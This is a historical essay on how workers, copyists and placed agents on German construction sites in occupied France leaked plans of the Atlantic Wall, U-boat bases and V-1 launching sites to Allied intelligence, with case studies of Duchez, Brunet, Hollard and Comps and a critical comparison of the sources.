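# Workers on German construction sites as intelligence sources in occupied Europe, 1940–1945

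## The building sites, the workers and what they could learn

Resistance groups and Allied intelligence services learned about German military works in occupied Europe partly from workers on the construction sites. Between 1940 and 1944 Germany built coastal defences from Norway to the Spanish border, known as the Atlantic Wall. It also built concrete U-boat shelters in the French Atlantic ports, and sites in northern France for launching V-weapons (a flying bomb and a rocket) against England. The Organisation Todt (OT), the German state's construction organisation, built most of these works. It had far too few Germans for the job, so it relied on private firms, many of them French, and on a mostly foreign workforce. Some of the people on these sites passed plans, measurements or observations to the resistance.

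Several of the best-known sources were not conscripts, although popular accounts often describe the source as a conscript who stole a plan. René Duchez, who took a map of the coastal defences from the OT's office in Caen in 1942, was a decorator who had come about some wallpapering. Jacques Stosskopf, who reported on the U-boats at Lorient, was a senior French naval engineer. André Comps, who copied drawings of a V-1 site in 1943, was a draughtsman who took the post at the request of a resistance network, a secret group that gathered information in occupied territory and sent it to the Allies. He can be called a placed agent, meaning a network member who takes a job on a site in order to report on it. Conscripts, hired men, contractors and placed agents saw different things and had different chances of getting word out. These differences also matter for the newer question of whether a project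 directed by an AI system would leak in the same way if it still needed human workers.

### The works

The Germans built the U-boat bases first. The navy chose five French ports, Brest, Lorient, Saint-Nazaire, La Pallice and Bordeaux, and builders started work at all five in 1941. In a typical base the submarines lay side by side in pens under a concrete roof several metres thick. Saint-Nazaire had fourteen pens and Brest fifteen. The Germans built similar shelters at Bergen and Trondheim in Norway.

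Coastal defence began piecemeal, with heavy gun batteries near Calais in 1940, and became a single programme only when Hitler ordered it in a directive of 23 March 1942. In August he demanded 15,000 concrete works by the following May, but the builders missed the target. From 1942 the Atlantic Wall was the main construction project in the French economy, according to Lemmes's *Collaboration in wartime France, 1940–1944* (2008), which uses the building trade to examine how French firms dealt with the occupier.

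Work for the V-weapons started in March 1943 with a huge bunker for the V-2 rocket at Watten, near Saint-Omer. Later that year crews began nearly a hundred small launching sites for the V-1, a pilotless flying bomb, in woods and farmland behind the Channel coast. Allied photo interpreters called them ski sites, because each had long storage buildings that curved at one end. Bombers wrecked most of them, and in 1944 the Germans turned to "modified sites", which were simpler and much better hidden.

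Together these programmes came to take up most of the French building industry's work. According to Lemmes, construction made up as much as half of French industry's work for the Germans, and German orders rose from about 50% of the building trade's turnover in 1942 to 80% in the first half of 1944. The OT became the largest employer in France, according to Dubernat's *L'organisation Todt* (2014).

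### From Berlin to the building site

Fritz Todt, the engineer in charge of Germany's motorways, founded the Organisation Todt (OT) in June 1938, days after Hitler had made him responsible for fortifications on the country's western border. Krebs records in *Organisation Todt* that about 342,000 people were working on these fortifications, known as the West Wall, by 1939. In occupied Europe, as on the West Wall, the OT planned, supplied and supervised the work, and private firms did the building. Todt died in an air crash in February 1942, and Albert Speer succeeded him as head of the OT and as armaments minister.

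When the military wanted a bunker on the French coast, the army's fortress engineers, or their counterparts in the navy or air force, chose the site and usually picked a standard design from a catalogue. The OT's headquarters in Berlin oversaw the whole programme, and its main office in Paris ran the work in France, Belgium and the Netherlands. Regional construction offices, called *Oberbauleitungen*, worked under the Paris office and supervised local offices, which managed groups of sites. A local or regional office gave the job to a German contractor, who brought engineers, foremen and some machinery. The contractor subcontracted much of the digging, carpentry, haulage and concreting to French or Belgian firms, which brought their own employees or took on whatever men the labour offices sent.

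Each step down this chain required sharing information. A subcontractor cannot build formwork without dimensions, or order cement without knowing how much concrete the job will take and by when. So wherever a French firm did more than supply labourers, the Germans had to share drawings, quantities and dates for at least part of the work.

The OT knew this and preferred to contract with German firms, partly for security. Lemmes found that some French firms contracted directly with the OT as early as 1941, although it is often said that they could do so only from 1944. Such contracts were rare until late 1943 and became more common once German firms no longer had the capacity. The usual arrangement throughout was a German main contractor with French subcontractors. Some French firms also worked under other French firms, formed consortia with them or, mostly in the case of big companies, entered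 joint ventures with Germans. Campenon Bernard, a large French builder, started as a subcontractor to the German firm Julius Berger at Brest and later became its partner. The two firms worked together on the submarine base at Bordeaux. A French firm in such a partnership presumably needed to understand much more of the job than a haulage subcontractor did.

In some places, French builders were at work before the Germans arrived. Two subsidiaries of Campenon Bernard had been extending the harbour at Brest since 1935. The German navy took over both the port works and the builders, and French navy ministry officials encouraged the firm to stay. Its engineers had known the harbour for years by the time the U-boats arrived.

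Information about the building sites had to spread across many firms. At least 500 German companies worked for the OT in France, and at least as many French ones. The German armed forces directly employed about as many again. Lemmes estimates that at least 1,000 to 1,500 French companies worked on German building projects of all kinds, a figure that British intelligence also reached. France had about 3,000 public-works firms, as well as some 161,000 small building businesses that mostly served private customers. Most of the companies on German contracts were probably public-works firms, in which case a third to a half of all public-works firms worked for the occupier at some point.

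Many of the firms were new. The German works prompted a wave of company foundings, as Barjot (1992) also notes in *L'industrie française des travaux publics (1940-1945)*. France had almost 20% more public-works companies in March 1945 than in 1939. Some of the new firms had no machines or building skills and simply recruited workers and rented them to the OT. Even the Germans found others hard to classify. A firm called Rittmann had a German founder and a French registration, and it posed as German or French depending on which paid better. The OT cared more about a firm's reliability than its registration and treated Rittmann as German. Reserving sensitive work for German firms therefore depended partly on which firms the OT counted as German.

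The main contractors supervised their French subcontractors on the OT's behalf, but there were too few German staff to do it closely. Lemmes calls control "in practice very loose", and French firms took advantage of this in many ways. They falsified accounts, worked slowly or badly, moved material and men to French sites, hid people who were evading labour service in Germany, and passed information to the resistance. Lemmes doesn't count cases, and he leaves open how firms generally used their freedom, so his evidence shows that they had opportunities but little about how often they took them. Barjot found few real collaborators or real resisters among the heads of these firms. Some exceptions did something of both, such as Jacques Foccart, later a confidant of Charles de Gaulle, who was still doing business with the OT in the autumn of 1943 when he began organising a resistance network in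 Normandy.

### The workforce

Men on the same site might be working on quite different terms. One might be a regular employee of a French builder that had taken a German contract, while another might have signed on with the OT or a German firm. A third might be a requisitioned worker, a civilian the authorities had ordered to work for the Germans. Requisitioned workers were usually paid and sometimes went home at night. The Vichy government, which ruled France under German supervision, gave itself the power to assign people to jobs in September 1942. In February 1943 it introduced the *Service du travail obligatoire* (STO), which called up whole age groups of young men, mostly for work in Germany.

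The STO blurred the line between volunteers and conscripts. A job on an OT site protected a man from being sent to Germany, so many young Frenchmen looked for one. These men were volunteers on paper, but they had signed up to escape something worse. Lemmes writes that French workers often refused to work in Germany but not to work for it. The publisher's summary of his later book on the OT in France and Italy, *Working in Hitler's Europe*, describes the organisation's work as forced labour for hundreds of thousands, but often also as "the choice of the lesser evil".

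Other groups had less choice or none. The OT drew on Spanish republicans who had fled to France when they lost the civil war in 1939 and were living in camps and in labour companies for foreigners. Many went to the Atlantic U-boat bases. The Germans had taken most French prisoners of war to the Reich but kept most colonial prisoners in France, and they put these men to work there too. North African civilians already living in France also worked on the coast. Some of the Poles came from families that had settled in the northern mining towns between the wars. Soviet prisoners of war and deported civilians worked in large numbers in Norway and, from 1942, on the Channel Islands. In 1943 the SS brought concentration camp prisoners to Alderney, one of those islands.

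The OT first tried to hire ordinary Belgian workers for the coast of northern France. Food was short, the camps were wretched, and too many of the men came home after a few weeks (Styven and Vanden Daelen, *Zurückgelassen*, 2022). The German military administration then had the Belgian labour offices call up Jewish men, whom they found through community registers and lists of Jews forced to close their businesses. Between 13 June and 12 September 1942, trains took at least 2,252 of them to OT camps in northern France, including 1,625 from Antwerp. The authorities sent 288 inland to Les Mazures in the Ardennes and the rest to Dannes, Camiers and other camps on or near the coast, where they built bunkers, trenches and roads for ten to fourteen hours a day. On 31 October 1942, the Germans deported most of the Antwerp men from northern France to Auschwitz-Birkenau.

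Exact figures like these are unusual. For the OT's sites in France as a whole, the total at any one time in 1943 and early 1944 was probably somewhere between 200,000 and 300,000, but published numbers vary a good deal, and they are often counting different things:

- A headcount on one day is much lower than the number who passed through in a year, especially where men left after a few weeks.
- Some totals cover the OT only. Others add the sites that the army, navy and air force ran with their own contractors.
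- Employees of French subcontractors may or may not appear, and workers whom one firm rented to another could appear twice.
- The OT's Paris office also covered Belgium and the Netherlands. The French départements of Nord and Pas-de-Calais, where many of the V-weapon sites lay, came under the German military commander in Brussels. "France" can therefore mean different areas.
- Guards may count as personnel. Some 10,000 French people joined auxiliary formations of the German navy, a transport corps and the OT, generally as armed guards.

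Breakdowns by nationality also do not show workers' legal status. A Spaniard on a site might have been hired or brought from a camp by the police, which made a great difference to how freely he could move about and talk.

### Who wanted the information

The main recipients of the intelligence were in London. The British Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, also called MI6) supported networks in France and received many of their reports. The Free French, de Gaulle's movement in exile, had their own intelligence service, usually known by its later initials, BCRA. It ran networks such as the *Confrérie Notre-Dame* but depended on the British for aircraft and radio links, and much of what it collected also reached SIS. The Belgian and Polish governments in exile also gathered intelligence in France.

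These services sent the material on to staffs with particular questions, some of which a labourer on the coast could answer without knowing that anyone had asked. Those planning a landing wanted to know where the guns were, which way they pointed and how much concrete covered them. The Admiralty wanted to know about the U-boat bases and the boats in them. From 1943 the air staff and a group of government scientists wanted any information about the V-weapons.

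### Presence, papers and purpose

A person's access, meaning what their job let them learn, can be divided into three kinds. *Presence* is being able to see the works, *papers* is being able to handle plans or other documents, and *purpose* is knowing what the works are for. A job could give any of these without the others.

Workers on a site could learn things that were hard to find out in any other way. The man who nailed up the formwork for a bunker's roof knew how thick the roof would be, which nobody could measure from outside once the concrete had set. He also knew how deep the foundations went and whether work had stopped for lack of cement, but he might know nothing about the next bunker along the beach.

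Plans and maps were more exact than a worker's memory, and they kept their detail better when passed on. Because the Germans used standard designs, one drawing could describe many bunkers that the person who copied it had never seen. A map could cover a whole stretch of coast. But the OT was so far behind its targets that many of the works on its drawings had not been built yet or never would be, and a labourer could check this better than a draughtsman could.

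Whether workers could tell what they were building depended heavily on the kind of site. Those on a U-boat base knew its purpose, because submarines were using the first pens while crews were still building the others. The purpose of a gun casemate with an opening towards the sea was nearly as obvious. At a ski site, however, crews put up a few oddly shaped buildings and a foundation for a ramp in a wood, for a weapon that was not there and that most people had never heard of. A worker could describe such a site accurately without knowing what it was for.

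The jobs that come up most often in accounts of these leaks differed roughly as follows.

| Job | Presence | Papers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labourer | Daily, often on one part of one site | Almost none | Clear for guns and U-boats, obscure for V-weapons |
| Lorry driver | Brief, but at several sites | Delivery notes, with loads and addresses | Seldom told; could compare sites |
| Draughtsman | The site office, perhaps the site | Working drawings with exact dimensions | Partly, from the drawings and office talk |
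| Decorator | Offices only | Whatever lay within reach | Only what a document made plain |
| Printer | None | Whole plans or notices, sometimes in many copies | Titles and legends |
| Contractor | Own part of the works, whenever needed | Drawings, quantities and deadlines for that part | Often enough to make a good guess |

These positions were typical, though luck or nerve could change them. A source's access had little to do with how long he spent on the works. A decorator who spent a morning in the right office might learn more than a labourer could in a year. But labourers were far more numerous, and a network with several of them could compare their accounts. The Jewish workers from Belgium were an extreme case, since they were on the sites all the time but had hardly anything else a source needed. Their orders mentioned the OT but did not say where they were going, and some threw notes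 from the trains to let their families know where they were, as Styven and Vanden Daelen describe.

A network could get around some of these limits by placing its own member on a site. Workers already there reported what they happened to see on the job, but the network could choose its agent's job for the documents the agent would handle, and could tell the agent beforehand what to look for.

To produce intelligence, a worker needed access, a reason to report, and a chain of people and places through which information could reach a network and then the Allies. Pay and coercion affected workers' reasons to report in ways that are not obvious. The OT had security units on the sites to watch for contacts between workers and networks.

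### Other ways of finding out

Workers were never the only source on these works, and it is easy to credit them with what others found out. Much of what networks reported came from people outside the fence. A farmer could see a new road going into a wood, a railwayman could count wagons of cement, and a fisherman could watch from the water as a battery went up. These people saw the sites only from a distance and had no papers. If a report gave only the location of German building work, it might have come from any of them.

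Photographic reconnaissance, the study of pictures taken from aircraft over enemy territory, was better than any worker at fixing a position and at showing the same spot week after week. It covered the whole coast, including places where no network had a member. But cloud, camouflage and finished roofs blocked the view, and interpreters had to work out from shapes what a thing was. The two sources worked best together, because interpreters could use a worker's report to decide where to look and then check the report against the photographs.

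Intercepted radio signals contained the Germans' own words, which might include the purpose of a site when the workers did not know it. But a building office in France could handle most of its business by telephone, post or courier, which British radio interception could not pick up.

Sabotage was a separate activity from gathering intelligence, although the same worker might do both. Spoiling a concrete mix or losing a delivery of steel damaged the bunker but gave the Allies no information about it. Sabotage could also make spying harder, since a man who drew the foreman's attention by working badly was in a poor position to copy a plan.

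## Plans that passed through local hands: Duchez and Brunet in Caen

A building programme as large as the Atlantic Wall produced a great many plans. Each bunker drawing had to be copied for the military client, the OT's local office, the German contractor who priced the job, the French subcontractor who priced part of it and the foreman who set out the formwork. If an engineer then moved a doorway or thickened the roof, they all needed new copies.

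Making the copies required special equipment. A printer placed a drawing, made on translucent paper, over a light-sensitive sheet and exposed them to strong light to produce a full-size duplicate. Once the drawing was in place, another copy took one more sheet of paper and a few minutes. Copying by hand, as André Comps later did with drawings of a V-1 site, was much slower. In Caen, the German army sent much of its copying to a French workshop until October 1942.

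Non-Germans could also reach plans that stayed in German offices. In August 1944 the OT's administration for Norway, Denmark and Finland had 6,096 staff, of whom 1,854 were not German. Offices also needed cleaners, electricians and painters, who could end up in the same room as plans for works they were not helping to build.

In Caen, a decorator named René Duchez took one map in 1942, while Henri Brunet, who owned the copying workshop, kept extra prints of German plans for a year and a half.

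### René Duchez and the map

Duchez, a house painter with his own business, joined the resistance well before he saw the map. According to *IN MEMORIAM*, a short biography on the military history site Theatrum Belli, a roofer he knew from work recruited him into a small group in autumn 1940. In spring 1942 the group joined Centurie, the intelligence network of a resistance movement called the *Organisation civile et militaire*. Duchez ran intelligence for its regional staff with help from his wife, Odette. The Caen group had about forty members, and Marcel Girard headed the network in Normandy.

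In May 1942 Duchez got a decorating job in a German office. In the usual account, he noticed the map while showing wallpaper samples to a German official. The theft took place on 8 May, according to *1944 : René Duchez dérobe des plans du Mur de l'Atlantique* (2024), a notice from AASSDN, an association for veterans of the French secret services.

The best-known version is in Collier's *Ten Thousand Eyes*, a popular history of Centurie with a foreword dated August 1957. Thomas F., a reader who reviewed the book online, summarises the scene. While Duchez was working on the walls, someone delivered a set of maps to the official, who then had to leave the room. Duchez wondered whether it was a trap. He took a map marked "Secret", hid it behind a picture (a mirror, in most other versions) and went home without it. Some time later he returned on the pretext of continuing the job and collected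 it. Leaving the map in the room meant that he would not have been caught with it if the official had missed it that afternoon or a guard had searched him at the door.

Centurie passed the map to Gilbert Renault, alias Colonel Rémy, who ran the *Confrérie Notre-Dame*. A large map could not be sent by radio, and Rémy was short of operators anyway because the Germans had arrested five in March. Papers had to travel by aircraft or boat. Collier relates that when Rémy flew to England in February 1942, he brought three sacks of reports weighing more than 100 pounds. This time he went by fishing boat, with the map in a biscuit tin. That detail appears in The Militaria Dealers' *An Historic Collection of French Resistance Artefacts*, a sales page for two armbands from Duchez's son. The page mentions a photograph of the tin on board, which Collier printed. The British had the map in June, about a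 month after the theft, according to WW2Days' *Allies Disrupt German Defenses in France*.

### Checking the story

Accounts disagree about whose office Duchez stole the plans from. Theatrum Belli says he found work at the Kommandantur, the local military command, but stole the plans from the Gestapo, the German secret police. AASSDN gives the same odd combination in almost the same words, so the two probably share a source and should count as one account. The Militaria Dealers first put him in the OT's building and then, further down the page, at the Kommandantur. WW2Days names the public works bureau that was building the defences, which must mean the OT.

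The OT is the most likely of the three, because it needed a map of the works to build them. The Kommandantur might have held a copy, but the Gestapo had no obvious use for one, and "Gestapo" may have been a loose word for the occupiers.

The order of events is a bigger problem. The Militaria Dealers say that London asked Centurie to find ways through the Atlantic Wall after the failed Allied raid on Dieppe, and that Duchez then applied for the job. HistClo, a popular history website, also starts its account with Dieppe. But the raid took place on 19 August 1942, more than three months after the date AASSDN gives for the theft and about two months after the map reached the British. A request after Dieppe may well have prompted some of Centurie's later work, but it can't have prompted the theft in May.

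London was already looking for sources on that coast in March 1942, when André Dewavrin, the head of the Free French intelligence service, showed Rémy a 200-mile gap in its networks between Saint-Malo and Le Havre and suggested trying Cherbourg. Collier describes this as a search for people rather than for a particular document. His account fits a theft in May much better than the Dieppe story does, since Duchez's group joined Centurie that spring.

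The chronology also affects what kind of source Duchez was. According to AASSDN, he sought the job to gather information about the Wall, which would make him a placed agent, though one with a real trade. In the summary by Thomas F., he took the map on a whim. Both could be true if he went in hoping to learn something but did not know there was a map to take.

The journey to England is better documented than the scene in the office. For the journey, Collier could question Rémy and draw on the memoirs of Rémy and Dewavrin. He also spent many hours with Girard and other people from the resistance in Caen, and studied papers and maps in French government archives. But Duchez had died in August 1948, nine years before Collier finished the book, so the account of what he did and thought while alone with the map must have come from people he had told. Collier also writes rather like a novelist,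 with dialogue and private thoughts, so the book's vivid details aren't necessarily well documented.

Odette Duchez told the story on French radio in 1964, when Collier's version was already in print. She had worked with her husband throughout, but there is no sign that she was in the office. The wallpaper samples, the mirror and the official's brief absence probably all come from what her husband told others.

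### What the map showed and what it was worth

The map covered the coast from Cherbourg to Honfleur, according to AASSDN. WW2Days describes it as running from Cherbourg almost to Le Havre, which is nearly the same stretch, since Honfleur and Le Havre face each other across the mouth of the Seine. The Militaria Dealers refer first to drawings for the Normandy section of the Wall and later to a plan of the Cotentin, the peninsula with Cherbourg near its tip. A map of the Cotentin alone would have been much less useful in 1944, because four of the five landing beaches lay further east.

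Descriptions of the map are suspiciously complete. According to the Militaria Dealers, it showed the positions of all the defences and shelters, along with underwater obstacles, beach barriers, passages and dummy minefields. But Hitler had made the Atlantic Wall a single programme only about six weeks before the map was stolen in May 1942, and most of the Wall in Normandy had not yet been built. The map must have shown mainly what the OT planned to build, and the dealers refer at one point to drawings of "planned fortifications".

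The claim that the 1942 map showed underwater obstacles is especially doubtful. Field Marshal Erwin Rommel, who took charge of the defences in late 1943, ordered the wooden beams and metal rails for the Normandy beaches in February 1944, according to WW2Days, and nearly 11,000 obstacles went up where the Allies would land. Someone probably attributed these later defences to the earlier map.

The map also could not show which troops the Allies would meet. The German 352nd Infantry Division, for example, arrived in the Calvados area only in March 1944, according to D-Day Overlord's *French resistance in Normandy*.

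The highest praise for the theft comes from people who took part in the events. Collier quotes General Omar Bradley, who led the American First Army on D-Day, calling it "an incredible and brilliant feat" and crediting it with keeping losses down. Rémy claimed that the plans helped the Allies to choose Normandy for the landings. His claim is hard to accept as it stands, because a map of Normandy's defences could not show whether they were weaker than those around Calais. Most of the works on the map were also unbuilt, so it could not show how strong they would be two years later. D-Day Overlord, a website that is generous to the resistance, concludes that the movement's precise effect on the landings can't be quantified; the effect of one map is even harder to isolate.

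Duchez's map gave the Allies an early outline of what the Germans intended, and it could show photo interpreters where to look for new digging. Intelligence staff in England analysed and updated the site plans that resisters sent them, according to D-Day Overlord, and the Caen group is supposed to have supplied more than 3,000 documents about the Atlantic Wall. By 1944 the later documents were probably more useful than the map.

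### Henri Brunet's extra copies

Brunet was born in Caen and had a cardboard business in Paris before the war. The army discharged him on health grounds, and after the defeat of 1940 he moved his family back to Caen and opened a small workshop for reproducing plans. A German staff officer soon told him to take on the German army's work or lose the premises. The fullest account of what followed is AASSDN's *Des copies des plans de la Wehrmacht détournées par un homme tranquille* (2023), by Marie Descours-Gatard. It draws on a 1963 article by the French general Raymond Pédron and on the file the Germans compiled for Brunet's trial.

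In early April 1941 Brunet met Louis Esparre, a government engineer and agent of SR Air, the French air force's intelligence service. Brunet agreed to give him whatever German documents he could copy. In April and May, a year before Duchez took the map, Brunet handed over about fifteen documents, including four or five plans of fortifications on the Normandy coast, two plans of the soil in coastal areas and a chart of a signals network.

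Two German non-commissioned officers sat in the workshop to keep watch, but they never checked how many prints Brunet had made. They wrote letters, read newspapers and wandered into the other rooms. Brunet told the court that they sometimes fell asleep or left altogether. He usually took the copies to Paris himself by train, and in 1942 he went every fortnight. Police tended to search luggage and underclothes, so he carried the plans under his arm, rolled in newspaper. Nobody caught him with them. French secret services then passed the material to the Allies.

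The later deliveries included general and detailed plans of fortifications, a map of the defences in one coastal sector, sketches of artillery positions, and plans of the port of Trouville and the Cherbourg naval dockyard. Brunet also copied papers of the 716th Infantry Division, which was stationed on the coast near Caen, including a list of its cover names and a chart of its telephone network.

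The number of plans he passed on is uncertain. The German court found that 4,000 had gone through his hands. *Henri Brunet Imprimeur et résistant*, a display by pupils of the École Henri Brunet in Caen, credits him with copying every one. But at the rate of his first two months, he would have handed over only about 140 by the time of his arrest, which would still be a large number for one source. That figure may be too low, because AASSDN warns that the accused had good reason to admit to as little as possible.

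Dewavrin's service may have had nobody in Collier's 200-mile gap between Saint-Malo and Le Havre in early 1942, but Brunet had been delivering plans from Caen to another French service for almost a year. It is unclear how quickly those plans reached London or which desk received them.

The Germans took a long time to stop Brunet. In February 1942 they realised that he had twice tried to keep back a copy. They questioned him, he apologised, and they let him go. In March, three German officers said they had seen nothing else unusual in his work. Later that year the Gestapo searched the workshop thoroughly and found nothing. Brunet then acted offended and demanded tighter supervision.

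In October a German counter-espionage officer came from Paris about a sketch that Brunet seemed to have passed on. After that, Brunet needed permission for each copying job. On 20 October he made a print without permission, and the Germans then ended all outside copying and bought their own machine.

By then the Germans also had a Gestapo agent inside the network. He called himself Rocher, claimed to be a police inspector working for de Gaulle, and offered a faster way of getting documents to England. Members trusted him and gave him copies that had come from Brunet's workshop. The Germans arrested Brunet on 11 November 1942 and the rest of the group over the following months.

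A military court in Paris tried them from 3 to 11 May 1943 and sentenced six people to death, among them Brunet and Esparre. (The school's display dates Brunet's sentence to 11 March, before the trial opened.) The judges noted that nobody had warned Brunet about espionage and blamed the German military authorities for "incomprehensible" carelessness. The Germans executed him on 20 September 1943.

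The trial also left a written record, which is why much more is known about Brunet's methods than Duchez's. Duchez was never tried. When the Gestapo came to his home in November 1943, he escaped, reportedly by posing as an angry customer, but they arrested Odette and deported her to the Ravensbrück concentration camp. The Germans caught other Centurie members in cases involving V-weapons, but neither AASSDN nor Theatrum Belli connects any arrest with the stolen map.

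### One theft and many copies

Duchez was in serious danger on perhaps two days, when he hid the map and when he fetched it. Brunet ran a smaller risk on each trip but took many more of them. If he went to Paris every fortnight from April 1941 until his arrest, he made about forty journeys. Even a 2% chance of capture on each would have made him slightly more likely than not to be caught on one of them. The danger turned out to come from the people who received the documents in Paris, rather than from the train journeys. A steady supply of documents needs a standing group to receive them, and Rocher had to fool only a few of its members.

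SIS is said to have feared that the Germans might notice the Duchez map was missing and change the works. Thomas F. mentions that the official was transferred soon after the theft, which may have helped to keep it quiet. Brunet's customers got back their originals and every print they had ordered, so nothing was missing. They could have caught him by counting the sheets of light-sensitive paper, but the two guards did not count anything.

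The Germans' options after a leak depended on what had leaked. A division can replace its cover names in a day, and an engineer can move a bunker that exists only on paper. Once the concrete has set, it is usually cheaper to leave the bunker there and accept that the enemy knows about it. When the Germans realised that Brunet was passing on plans, they changed the rules for copying, but AASSDN mentions no change to the fortifications.

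Documents also went out of date at different speeds. Brunet's soil plans would have been as good in 1944 as in 1941, and a harbour plan nearly as good. A map of planned fortifications became inaccurate as soon as the builders fell behind or the army changed its plans. Repeatedly copying the latest version can correct for this, but only while the source survives. Brunet's supply ended nineteen months before the landings, and the Germans built much of the Wall after that. WW2Days attributes part of the later information to French labourers and Italian prisoners of war working on Rommel's defences. Few of them can have had plans to hand over, but they knew what had been built that week.

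## What a worker could see and copy: the V-1 launching sites

In 1943 a small network run by Michel Hollard saw the V-1 launching sites in northern France and obtained a copy of their drawings. Hollard was an engineer in his forties who had resigned from his firm when he learned that it would supply arms to the Germans. He then worked for a company that made gas generators, which let cars run on wood or charcoal, and the job gave him a reason to travel around France looking for wood.

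In May 1941 Hollard crossed into Switzerland and offered his services to the British embassy in Bern, which turned him away. The British made enquiries about him and accepted when he came back a month later. His network, which was named AGIR ("to act") only after the war, worked directly for SIS and had no contact with other resistance groups. It did not use radio. He carried the reports to Switzerland himself about every three weeks, and crossed the border 98 times in all. At its largest the network had about 200 agents and informants, many of them railwaymen.

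### From Rouen to Bern

In summer 1943 a railway engineer in Rouen, whose name appears as both Daudemard and Daudenard, told Hollard about odd building work in Upper Normandy. In Lichfield's *The man who saved London* (2003), Hollard then goes to Rouen dressed as a Protestant pastor, shows a local official a briefcase full of religious tracts and says he is concerned for the morals of the conscripted French labourers. The official gives him a list of the building sites. In Normandy Then and Now's *A modest WW2 Resistance hero and the V-1 flying bomb* (2018), the disguise gets him only a travel permit, and he has to find the sites himself.

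Hollard then changed into a labourer's clothes and pushed a wheelbarrow on to one of the sites. Lichfield places this visit at Auffay and Normandy Then and Now at Bonnetot-le-Faubourg, but the two are close together, and Hollard probably walked to Bonnetot from the station at Auffay. He saw low buildings, a strip of concrete and a blue string marking out a long straight line. He measured the string's direction with a compass. In Paris, he drew the line on a map and found that it pointed to London.

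Most of this story probably comes from Hollard himself, who talked at length to the journalist George Martelli for a book published in 1960. If it is accurate, he saw only what the labourers saw every day, but they had no reason to take a compass bearing along a piece of string.

The SIS representative in Bern had little interest, but London told Hollard to put all his effort into the sites. In September he reported six of them: Bonnetot-le-Faubourg, Auffay, Tôtes, Ribeaucourt, Maison-Ponthieu and Bois Carré. He and four colleagues also searched by bicycle from the Pas-de-Calais to Cherbourg. According to Normandy Then and Now, they had found more than 60 places after three weeks and more than 100 by mid-November.

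### A draughtsman at Bois Carré

Bois Carré is a wood near the village of Yvrench, about ten miles north-east of Abbeville. Hollard arranged for André Comps, a young engineer, to get a job there as a draughtsman. Comps drew a plan of every building on the site. The drawing of the launching ramp was harder to get because a German engineer kept it in his overcoat. But the engineer left the coat behind when he went to the latrine every morning, and Comps copied the drawing while he was away.

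The sketch of the site was headed "Yvrench B2". "B2" stood for *Bois Carré* ("square wood"), since *carré* also means "squared". The code was meant to confuse any German who found the sketch, but the name of the village, Yvrench, was not disguised.

Comps was a placed agent in the full sense, because Hollard had already been inside a site and knew what information he still needed. Like Brunet in Caen, Comps left the originals where the Germans expected to find them.

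The drawings did not show the weapon itself. Railwaymen noticed unusual shipments going to Auffay, and the station staff there got Hollard into a shed where V-1s lay in pieces. He measured the parts and took a sketch to Switzerland. The British could compare it with a Danish officer's sketch of a V-1 that had crashed on the island of Bornholm in August 1943.

Hollard's work ended on 5 February 1944, when the Germans arrested him and several colleagues in a Paris café after someone betrayed them. He survived torture and the Neuengamme concentration camp.

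### When did London first hear of the site?

Accounts of the discovery differ by up to two months on when the first agent's report arrived. Hollard's list of six sites dates from September. *The Flying Bomb*, part of the British official history, treats as the important report a description of Bois Carré that arrived towards the end of October, a few days before an aircraft photographed the site. *CROSSBOW*, a chapter of the American official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, dates the site's discovery by aircraft to 24 October, after reports from agents. NCAP's *Operation Crossbow*, a page from a British archive of aerial photographs, begins with a message from the start of November that a French construction firm was working on eight sites for the Germans. According to Lichfield, Comps's sketches also reached SIS in November.

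There was probably more than one report, since a list of places is different from a description of one site or a set of drawings. The message about the French firm may not have come from Hollard's network. Its sender knew about the firm's contracts, which suggests a source in the contractor's office rather than a labourer on one of the sites.

An RAF Mosquito photographed the ski-shaped buildings on 28 October, and a second flight on 3 November confirmed a concrete platform pointing at London. The second flight fits the British official account well. The Air Ministry's *Rhubarb operations, Noball targets, Yvrench Bois de Carre* (1943) is dated 9 November, so the site was on file as a target within a week. ("Noball" was the code name for a V-weapon target.) The November message therefore can't have been the first news of Bois Carré, though it may have been the photo interpreters' first news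 of the other sites.

### What the drawings added to the photographs

The photographs of Bois Carré showed a platform about thirty feet long and twelve feet wide, three rectangular buildings, one of them square, and three buildings shaped like skis, though the American official history counts only two. Drawings could also show the doors, inside walls and materials, and how a missile would move from one building to the next.

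A V-1 was to arrive at the site in parts. The crew would store it in one of the ski-shaped buildings, whose curved end protected the contents from bomb blast, and would later fit the wings. They would then set its compass in the square building, move it to the ramp, fuel it and fire it with a steam catapult.

The square building was the hardest to understand from the air. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, another chapter of the British official history, explains that an automatic pilot flew the V-1 and a magnetic compass kept it on course. Nearby iron could make the compass point the wrong way, and the V-1 had a steel casing. The crew therefore hung the missile in the square building, which contained no magnetic metal, pointed it towards the target and beat the casing with a mallet until its magnetism lined up properly.

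Concrete buildings ordinarily contain steel bars, and a construction drawing can show whether they are there when a photograph cannot. Comps copied the drawing for the compass building, and R. V. Jones, who had worked on scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, published it in 1978. A building without iron suggests that a compass will be set in it, and therefore that the weapon will have to steer itself, since a long-range gun would not need a compass.

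Lichfield's claim that the sketches finally persuaded British intelligence of the danger is too strong. According to *The Flying Bomb*, the British still had no proof that the sites were for pilotless aircraft. They got it from photographs taken on 28 November at Zinnowitz, where the V-1 crews trained, and at nearby Peenemünde, the German research station on the Baltic. The photographs showed buildings at Zinnowitz like those at Bois Carré, and a small aircraft on a ramp at Peenemünde. Some people still had doubts, including General Carl Spaatz, a senior American air commander, who thought in February 1944 that the sites might be a German trick.

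### The line of the ramp

London lies roughly north-west of Yvrench, about 200 km away. If a ramp points slightly to one side of a target, the miss at that distance is

200 km × tan(error in degrees)

which comes to about 3.5 km for an error of one degree. Greater London is roughly 45 km across, so a line from Yvrench could be six degrees off in either direction and still cross the city. Hollard's pocket compass was good enough for that, provided that he allowed for the difference between magnetic and true north, which was several degrees in northern France at the time.

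Measuring the line from a photograph was difficult. At 1:18,000, the scale of the RAF's big December survey, a thirty-foot platform is half a millimetre long. An interpreter who misjudged the position of one end by a twentieth of a millimetre would get the direction wrong by nearly six degrees, or about 20 km at London. Larger-scale photographs reduced the problem, as did the ramp once it was built. A measurement on the ground provided an independent check.

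The line of a single ramp gives only a direction. The line from Yvrench through London continues to Birmingham, so the British could not rule out Birmingham from that ramp alone until they knew the weapon's range. A line from Bonnetot, further south-west, crosses the first at London. By December the interpreters had many such lines. The sites in the Pas-de-Calais all pointed to London, and those near Cherbourg to Bristol.

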